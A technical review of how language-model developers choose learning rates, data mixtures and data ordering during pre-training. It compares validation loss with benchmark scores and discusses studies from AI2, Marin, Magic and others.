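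| Text used to continue | Peak learning rate 0.0003 | Peak learning rate 0.0006 |
|---|---|---|
| The Pile | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| SlimPajama | 0.35 | 0.45 |

Doubling the learning rate added 0.10 to the jump on either text, and switching to new text added 0.25 at either rate, so raising the rate caused damage even when the data stayed the same. But the experiment measured the temporary loss of old abilities, not how well the model learned the new text or how capable it became.

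That jump matters for anyone who chooses a learning rate from short trials. In *Thomson*, Chen, Parker and colleagues (2026) describe how Thomson Reuters built models for legal, tax and other professional work by continuing to train open Qwen models. They chose the peak learning rate for continued pre-training by running short pilots and taking the rate with the lowest stable training loss. This method takes little compute and helps avoid rates that make training diverge, and training loss is a fair substitute for validation loss as long as the pilots do not repeat text. But a short pilot includes the whole initial jump in loss and may end before the model recovers, which favours a low rate. Tokens the model already predicts well also get most of the weight in the average loss.

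The finished model averaged 78.5 on the team's own collection of benchmarks, compared with 73.0 for the Qwen model it started from. This makes it unlikely that the chosen rate was badly wrong, but does not show that it was the best one, because Chen, Parker and colleagues also trained the model in several later stages.

Choosing by benchmarks instead can favour higher rates. *End-to-End Context Compression at Scale* (2026) compares three learning rates for the continued pre-training of models that read long inputs with every 16 tokens compressed into one. After fine-tuning, the highest rate, 0.00001, did best on all seven measures. On GSM8K the model scored 66.9% at 0.000001, 72.3% at 0.000003 and 74.5% at 0.00001. The optimum may be higher still, since no higher rate was tried. However, the compressed input was new to the models, so the sweep does not show which rate suits familiar text.

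Developers differ widely in how much they lower the learning rate after the main pre-training. For its later stages, Yandex cut the peak rate from 0.00082 to 0.000041, a twentieth, whereas *ZGCM-1* only halved its peak rate. Both used the Muon optimizer. Yandex also halved its batch size, and the two groups' later stages differ in length and content, so these figures do not show which choice was better.

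No published experiment seems to vary both the share of familiar tokens and the learning rate, and then measure capability. *Perplexity-Aware Data Scaling Law* varied how surprising the text was, but used a peak learning rate of 0.00001 for every selection. A developer can run a small version of the missing experiment by grouping validation tokens by the starting model's loss on them, and reporting each group's loss for every candidate learning rate. If a higher rate lowers the loss on difficult but learnable tokens while slightly raising it on familiar ones, the average loss alone cannot show which rate is better, and the developer should compare the candidates on benchmarks after fine-tuning.

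## Choosing the data mixture by validation loss

Tuning the data mixture often improves a model more than tuning any other setting. At Yandex, a new mixture raised benchmark scores several times as much as a new learning rate and batch size did. But validation loss is a worse guide to the mixture than to any other setting. Unlike models trained at two learning rates, models trained on two mixtures have learned from different text, and any validation set resembles one of the mixtures more than the other.

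### Why the ranking depends on the validation text

Suppose a developer trains the same model on two mixtures, A and B, and B contains more code. The table gives each model's loss on web text, on code, and on two validation sets that combine them.

| | Web text | Code | Set with 90% web text | Set with equal shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture A | 2.40 | 1.20 | 2.28 | 1.80 |
| Mixture B | 2.45 | 0.95 | 2.30 | 1.70 |

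Mixture A has the lower loss on the validation set that is mostly web text, and mixture B has the lower loss on the evenly split set, although the two models are the same in both comparisons. B's loss is 0.05 higher on web text and 0.25 lower on code, so B wins whenever code makes up more than a sixth of the validation tokens. The developer can't determine from the losses alone whether code should count for more than that.

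Drawing the validation set from each candidate's own training mixture makes the problem worse, because the candidates are then evaluated on different text. If A is 90% web text and B is half web text and half code, A has a loss of 2.28 on its own mixture and B has a loss of 1.70. Most of that gap arises because code is easier to predict. A mixture of highly repetitive text would have a lower loss than either.

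A simple model shows how strongly the validation set can shape the answer. Suppose that the loss on source i falls as a power of the tokens the model sees from it, so that the reducible part is aᵢ × (pᵢD)^−β. Here pᵢ is the source's share of the D training tokens. If the source makes up a share wᵢ of the validation set, the training shares that minimise validation loss are

pᵢ ∝ (wᵢ × aᵢ)^(1/(1+β))

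With β = 0.3 and equal aᵢ, the best training mixture is 84% web text if the validation set is 90% web text, and evenly split if the validation set is evenly split. The model leaves out any transfer between web text and code. Even so, a developer who chooses the mixture by validation loss will mostly recover the mixture of the validation set.

The Allen Institute for AI (AI2), which develops the open Olmo models, ran into the A and B problem in practice. *A tour of data, eval, and scaling language models with Olmo* (Heineman, 2026) compares models with 7 billion parameters after 500 billion tokens of training. The Olmo 3 data gave a higher loss on C4 than the Olmo 2 data, so a team choosing data by C4 loss would have kept the older mixture. But the Olmo 3 data gave a lower loss on the answers to mathematics and Python problems.

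One remedy is to report the losses on different texts separately. Magic, a company that builds coding models, did this to compare its base models with open models from other developers. The table gives some of the losses, in bits per byte, from Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026).

| Base model | Private code | Research papers | Mathematical reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| New model, 10²⁴ operations | 0.194 | 0.383 | 0.587 |
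| New model, 10²³ operations | 0.202 | 0.407 | 0.647 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.202 | 0.404 | 0.678 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 0.203 | 0.406 | 0.619 |
| Kimi K2 | 0.205 | 0.421 | 0.695 |

The largest new model has the lowest loss on all three texts, so it ranks first however a developer weights them. The smaller one beats Kimi K2 on every text, but whether it beats DeepSeek V4 Pro and Nemotron 3 Ultra depends on the text. The size of the advantage also varies. Magic estimates that its recipe reaches Nemotron's loss with 47 times less computation on private code, but only 15 times less on mathematical reasoning. These recipes differ in architecture as well as data, but the same logic applies to mixtures. If one mixture has the lower loss on every kind of text that matters, a developer can choose it by loss alone. If each mixture does better on a different kind of text, as with A and B, the choice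 depends on what the developer wants the model to do.

### The effect of the learning rate on the ranking

Even with a fixed validation set, the better of two datasets can change with the learning rate. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, studied this with 23 data recipes:

- ten versions of the Pile, with different shares of its sources or one source left out
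- three public web corpora: C4, DCLM and RefinedWeb
- six blends of higher- and lower-quality web pages, from 50:50 to 100:0
- four versions of DCLM with stricter rules against repetitive pages

Data teams normally train one proxy model on each recipe, with the same hyperparameters for all, and recommend the recipe with the lowest loss. The team that trains the full model then tunes the hyperparameters for that recipe. Wang, Wu and colleagues therefore defined the best recipe as the one with the lowest validation loss after tuning. To find it, they trained target models with 774 million and 1 billion parameters on each recipe, using 72 combinations of learning rate, batch size and weight decay. The proxies were three models with 70 million or 125 million parameters, and they trained every model on 20 tokens per parameter. The project took more than 20,000 runs.

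At the usual learning rates of 0.0003 to 0.001, the proxies ranked the recipes differently from the tuned target models, with a rank correlation below 0.75. In one comparison, DCLM beat a more strictly filtered version of itself at one learning rate and lost to it at a slightly higher one. Among the six quality blends, the 70:30 blend had the lowest loss at a rate of 0.003. After tuning, its loss was more than 0.05 higher than the 50:50 blend's, a large gap when choosing data. Recipes with more high-quality text needed higher learning rates.

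A single step of gradient descent shows how the order can change. If η is the learning rate, the step changes the validation loss by about

ΔL ≈ −η × a + ½ × η² × b

The alignment a is the dot product of the gradients on the training and validation text, and it is large when the two gradients point in similar directions. The term b measures how sharply the validation loss curves along the step. Suppose one recipe has a = 1.0 and b = 2,000, and another has a = 0.9 and b = 1,000. The first lowers the validation loss more when the learning rate is below 0.0002, and the second lowers it more at higher learning rates.

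Wang, Wu and colleagues propose training the proxies at a very low learning rate, about 0.00001 to 0.000001, where the alignment term dominates. With rates below 0.0001, the rank correlation with the tuned target models rose above 0.92 for all three proxies, and above 0.95 between a 125-million-parameter proxy and the 1-billion-parameter target. The ranking also settled early at the low rates, where a 70-million-parameter proxy had a rank correlation above 0.95 after 3,000 of its 11,000 updates. Changing the proxy's batch size or weight decay had little effect as long as the learning rate stayed low.

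These proxies hardly learn the language. The 125-million-parameter model makes about 19,000 updates, and the AdamW optimizer changes each parameter by roughly the learning rate at each update. At a rate of 0.000001, no parameter can move much more than 0.02, which is about the typical size of its random starting value. As Wang, Wu and colleagues explain, the loss of such a model mostly reflects how closely the training text resembles the validation text, so the choice of validation text matters even more. They measured loss on the Pile, and ten of their 23 recipes came from it. The 50:50 quality blend may have won because its lower-quality half looked more like the Pile, not because it would make a more capable model.

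The study also included five multiple-choice benchmarks, such as HellaSwag and ARC-Easy. Low learning rates improved the agreement between how recipes rank on small models and on large ones for nearly all of these measures as well. That agreement doesn't establish that the recipe with the lowest loss on the Pile gives the best benchmark scores. The closest test of that claim is the comparison of DCLM with its filtered version, in which the two datasets' order by loss and by average benchmark accuracy switched together.

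### The proof for random-feature models

Wang, Wu and colleagues prove a version of their claim for a much simpler kind of model, the random-feature model. This is a two-layer network with m units in which training changes only the second layer, while the first keeps its random starting values. Each dataset D has a function f_D that gives the correct output for every input, with no noise. The best validation loss obtainable from D is the loss of a model that reproduces f_D exactly, written L_val(f_D).

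The theorem concerns two datasets whose best losses differ. If the network is wide enough, training is long enough and the learning rate is small enough, the model trained on the dataset with the lower best loss also has the lower expected validation loss.

- The validation loss of a trained model can differ from L_val(f_D) only by an amount that shrinks with the model's remaining error on D itself. The bound is looser when the validation set contains many inputs that are rare in D.
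- The remaining error on D has three main sources. A finite set of random features cannot represent f_D perfectly, which costs at most C/m for some constant C. Noise from small batches adds a term proportional to η/(Bm), where B is the batch size. Stopping after T updates leaves a term proportional to (1 − ηλ)^T, where λ is a positive constant.
- A large m, a large T and a small η make all of these terms small. The proof makes them small enough that each model's loss lies within a third of the gap between the two best losses. If the best losses are 1.0 and 1.3, for instance, the trained models end at no more than 1.1 and no less than 1.2, so their order cannot change.

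The theorem's conditions differ considerably from those of the experiments. The learning rate must be small but at least a constant divided by T, because below that the model does not finish learning. The proxies trained at 0.000001 are probably far from finished. The proof also assumes that each input has a single correct output, whereas a text can continue in many ways.

A further limit, which matters more for mixtures, is that the theorem distinguishes datasets only by the functions a model learns from them. Two mixtures of the same sources in different shares lead a model to learn nearly the same continuation after any given passage, and differ only in how often each kind of passage occurs. Their best losses are then almost equal, so the theorem doesn't rank them. It is more useful for choosing between clean and corrupted data than between 10% and 30% code.

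### Fitting benchmark results to mixtures

Several developers now choose mixtures by results on benchmarks. Chen, Murray and colleagues (2026), in *Olmix*, describe the method that AI2 used for Olmo 3. Developers train many proxy models, each on a randomly drawn mixture, and score them on a set of tasks. They fit a regression from the shares in each mixture to the scores, and then solve for the shares with the best predicted score. For task i the regression is

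fᵢ(p) = cᵢ + exp(Aᵢ · p)

where p lists the shares of the sources and Aᵢ holds one coefficient for each source. A source that helps with the task has a negative coefficient, so a larger share of it moves the score down towards the floor cᵢ, with diminishing returns. The function is convex, and so is the average over tasks, which makes the minimum easy to find.

The score is the loss, in bits per byte, on the correct answers to 52 tasks in mathematics, code and common-sense questions. AI2 still chooses data by next-token loss, but measures it on benchmark answers instead of general text. *Generative Curation Yields Bigger and Better Data for Pretraining LLMs* (Liang, 2026) also compares web corpora by bits per byte on two evaluation suites. Models trained on pages that a language model had selected and cleaned had up to 12.9% lower bits per byte than models trained on two standard corpora,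 DCLM and Nemotron-CC.

Chen, Murray and colleagues tested the main choices in the method, using DCLM divided into 24 topics as the sources. Proxies with 30 million parameters ranked mixtures much as models with 1 billion did (rank correlation 0.90), but proxies with 1 million matched the larger models' ranking less closely (0.73). The number of proxy runs had to grow in proportion to the number of sources, and they recommend at least 3 × (m + 1) runs for m sources. Fitting a separate regression for each task gave the lowest final score, 0.765 bits per byte, compared with 0.774 for a single regression on the average and 0.777 for grouping the tasks into mathematics, code and question-answering.

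Models trained on the mixture with the best (lowest) predicted score did worse than models trained on a mixture that a penalty had pulled back towards the natural distribution, in which each source's share is proportional to the amount of text available from it. The regression makes errors, and minimising its prediction tends to select mixtures whose scores it underestimates.

The amount of available text also limits which mixtures the method can choose. If a run uses R tokens and source j has Nⱼ, the method requires the source's share pⱼ to be at most kNⱼ/R, so that no text appears more than k times. Without this limit, a mixture with 40% code would repeat the code eight times if code made up only 5% of the data. The method raised the share of pages about software development when the limit was loose, but added less useful topics such as literature when it was tight.

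In a simulation of AI2's own work, the set of data sources changed five times, ending with 64 sources. Recomputing the mixture after every change took 832 proxy runs and improved the score by 12.2% over the natural distribution. Reusing most of the earlier shares took 272 runs and improved it by 12.0%. The proxies are so small that all 832 runs together use about three-quarters of the computation needed to train a single billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens.

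However, the natural distribution is an easy baseline to beat. *Aioli* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2025) found that no existing method for learning a mixture consistently beat stratified sampling, which draws equally from every group of data. That comparison predates *Olmix*, and *Olmix* does not include equal shares among its baselines. The 12% improvement is in the quantity that the method minimises, so the gain in correct answers could be larger or smaller.

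Marin, an Open Athena project that develops language models in public, divides its data much more finely. *Curating 25 Trillion Tokens for LLM Pretraining* (Held, 2026) describes how the team started with 152 open datasets containing 25.25 trillion tokens and sorted the documents into 40 topics and five levels of quality, giving 200 buckets. The team then trained just over 1,000 small models on different mixtures and fitted a regression to predict benchmark performance from the buckets' sampling weights. This was about five runs per bucket, more than the three that *Olmix* recommends.

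The same team uses loss for other purposes. Hall (2026) reports in *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* that a run with 129 billion parameters finished within 1% of the loss the team had forecast. Forecasts like this work because the text stays the same. The team's largest model finished pre-training in November 2026 after 18 trillion tokens, and Dial (2026) shows in *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* that the team updated the data mixture during the run. Training loss is averaged over different text before and after such an update, so a change in loss at that point is not evidence of whether the new mixture is better.

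### What choosing by benchmarks costs

In small models, benchmark scores change only slightly when the data mixture changes. AI2 ran into this while developing OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model. *Comparison of eval metrics for OLMoE data ablations* compares two models of a billion parameters each, one trained on roughly the data of an earlier OLMo model (Dolma 1.7) and one on roughly the DCLM mixture. It repeats the comparison with more training, and gives the length of each run as a multiple of the compute-optimal amount of data.

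| Benchmark average | Dolma 1.7, twice the optimal data | DCLM, twice | Dolma 1.7, five times | DCLM, five times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine core tasks | 47.6 | 49.0 | 51.2 | 52.2 |
| All tasks | 39.6 | 39.9 | 41.0 | 42.4 |
| MMLU | 28.6 | 30.9 | 30.3 | 33.2 |

The two general averages rose by 0.3 to 1.4 points, or 1% to 3%. For a similar pair of mixtures, the DCLM paper had reported a rise from about 26 to 30, roughly 15%, on its own benchmarks. AI2's researchers concluded that their benchmarks were much less sensitive to data and suggested adopting DCLM's.

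The percentages exaggerate the difference, because a low starting score makes any gain look larger. The rise on MMLU from 28.6 to 30.9, for instance, is small in points but large compared with the model's lead over guessing. In points, the score rose by about 4 on the DCLM set and by 1.4 on the nine core tasks, which is still a difference of nearly three to one. A rise of 1.4 points is no larger than the noise between checkpoints on some single benchmarks, so a developer using only the core tasks could easily have missed an improvement that was visible on the DCLM set.

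AI2 later used two sets of measures for Olmo 3. Heineman describes a suite scored in bits per byte for decisions made with models of 30 million to 1 billion parameters, where accuracy gives little signal. For larger models, the team grouped benchmarks into clusters such as mathematics, code and open-ended question-answering, and tracked the average of each cluster. The clusters depended more on the format of the questions than on their subject, and tasks moved to a different cluster when the team rewrote their open-ended questions as multiple-choice ones.

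Averages of benchmarks have weights too. *Olmix* counts the subsets of a task, such as its versions in different programming languages, as separate tasks, so a benchmark with many subsets has more influence on the final mixture than one with a single part. If most of the tasks tested web knowledge, mixture A in the example above might win again. The advantage of benchmarks is that the weights apply to tasks, which a developer can compare with what users need, rather than to amounts of text.

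Benchmark answers in the training data are a greater danger when developers use the same benchmarks to choose the data. If a bucket contains copies of test questions, models trained on more of it will score higher, and the regression will assign it a larger share. Marin tries to prevent this by deleting every document that shares a 13-word sequence with a benchmark. This removed 13.66 billion tokens, but exact matching does not catch paraphrased questions.

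Despite these drawbacks, there is little alternative to benchmarks when comparing very different corpora. For *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and Jerry Han combined model designs from 2019 to 2025 with public text collections from the same years. Because the training data varied, they measured performance on OLMES, a suite of ten fairly easy benchmarks, instead of using loss on a fixed text. They trained several copies of their models from different random seeds to reduce the extra noise from the benchmarks. At their largest budget of 10¹⁹ operations, the newer data reduced the computation needed for the same performance by a factor of 12, and the newer designs reduced it by a factor of 3.7.

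They also found that data and design contributed almost independently, with the sum of the two effects explaining 88% of the variation in scores. This is compatible with the finding that a small change of learning rate can reverse the order of two datasets, because the comparisons differ in scale. The corpora of 2019 and 2025 are so different that no reasonable design would reverse their order, but the remaining 12% of the variation leaves room for reversals among similar corpora. A budget of 10¹⁹ operations is enough for a compute-optimal model of only about 290 million parameters. Patel and Han suggest that data quality may matter less in larger models, which have the capacity to learn from worse text without losing as much of what they learn from good text.

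### Where in the run to put the best data

Developers can also reorder the text without changing the overall mixture. Many save their best data for the end of pre-training, when the learning rate is low. *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs* (Bergsma, Dey and Hestness, 2025) shows that the end is often the wrong place to put it.

A training re-evaluation curve shows the finished model's loss on each batch it trained on, in training order. If θ_T are the final parameters and B_t is the batch at update t, the curve is L(B_t; θ_T) for every t. The model has partly forgotten the early batches, so its loss on them is close to its loss on new text. The loss is lowest on the batches the model has retained best. Bergsma and colleagues proposed that good data would help the finished model most if it appeared at that point in training.

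They could predict the shape of the curve without training the model. With weight decay λ and learning rate ηᵢ at update i, AdamW's final parameters are a weighted sum of all the updates, in which update i has the weight

cᵢ = ηᵢλ × (1 − ηᵢ₊₁λ) × … × (1 − η_Tλ)

Later updates count for more unless the learning rate has fallen. For a constant learning rate, the weights depend on the ratio B/(ηλD), which *Power Lines* uses for choosing weight decay. If that ratio is 0.2, the last tenth of the run contributes about 39% of the total weight and the first half contributes about 8%. Old updates also lose value because the rest of the model changes around them. To allow for this, the predicted curve is

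1 − √c(t) × t^m

where t is the fraction of the run completed, c(t) is the weight scaled to a maximum of 1, and m is an exponent fitted on small models. Predictions fitted on models with 111 million parameters matched the shape of the real curves for models with up to 3.3 billion, with a correlation of about 0.98.

To test the placement, Bergsma and colleagues trained models with 610 million parameters on 45 billion tokens of general text and 5 billion tokens of a blend containing 30% code. Under each of three learning-rate schedules, they trained ten models, each with the code blend in a different tenth of the run. Under every schedule, validation loss on the code blend was lowest for the model trained on it where the curve was lowest. When the learning rate dropped to a hundredth of its peak after 70% of the run, the best position was before the drop, although the training loss fell fastest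 after it. Only the best position beat spreading the code blend evenly through the run.

The curve can explain a result from Llama 3, Meta's family of open models. Meta finished pre-training with the practice problems that accompany GSM8K, and found a strong gain for its 8-billion-parameter model but none for its 405-billion-parameter model. The larger model's final phase covered 40 million tokens at a batch size of 16 million, or about three updates, while the learning rate fell from 0.0000008 to zero. The weights cᵢ for those updates are close to zero, so the model would have retained almost nothing from them. Bergsma and colleagues did not retrain any model to confirm this.

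They also used the curve on a 3.9-billion-parameter model already trained on 900 billion tokens. They continued its training for 18 billion tokens and inserted 1.3 billion tokens rich in mathematics. Inserting these halfway through gave a lower loss on mathematical web text than inserting them at the end, at each of three learning rates. At the highest rate, the model was worse after the extra training than before it, even with the better placement.

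All of these tests measured success by loss on text like the inserted data. Lower loss on code is a reasonable sign that a model has learned more about code, but the placements that gave the lowest loss on the code blend also raised loss on general text the most. Choosing where to place the code therefore involves the same trade-off as choosing between mixtures A and B, even when the total amount of code is fixed.

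The curves do not help a developer choose the learning rate or its schedule. A lower point on the curve meant a better place for the code within one schedule, but not reliably across schedules. Code placed in the last tenth of a run whose learning rate fell to a tenth of its peak was at a higher point on the curve than many placements in a run that decayed to zero, but it gave a lower validation loss. Bergsma and colleagues suggest that a model can have a low loss on its old batches either because it memorised them or because it learned something general, and the curve does not distinguish the two.
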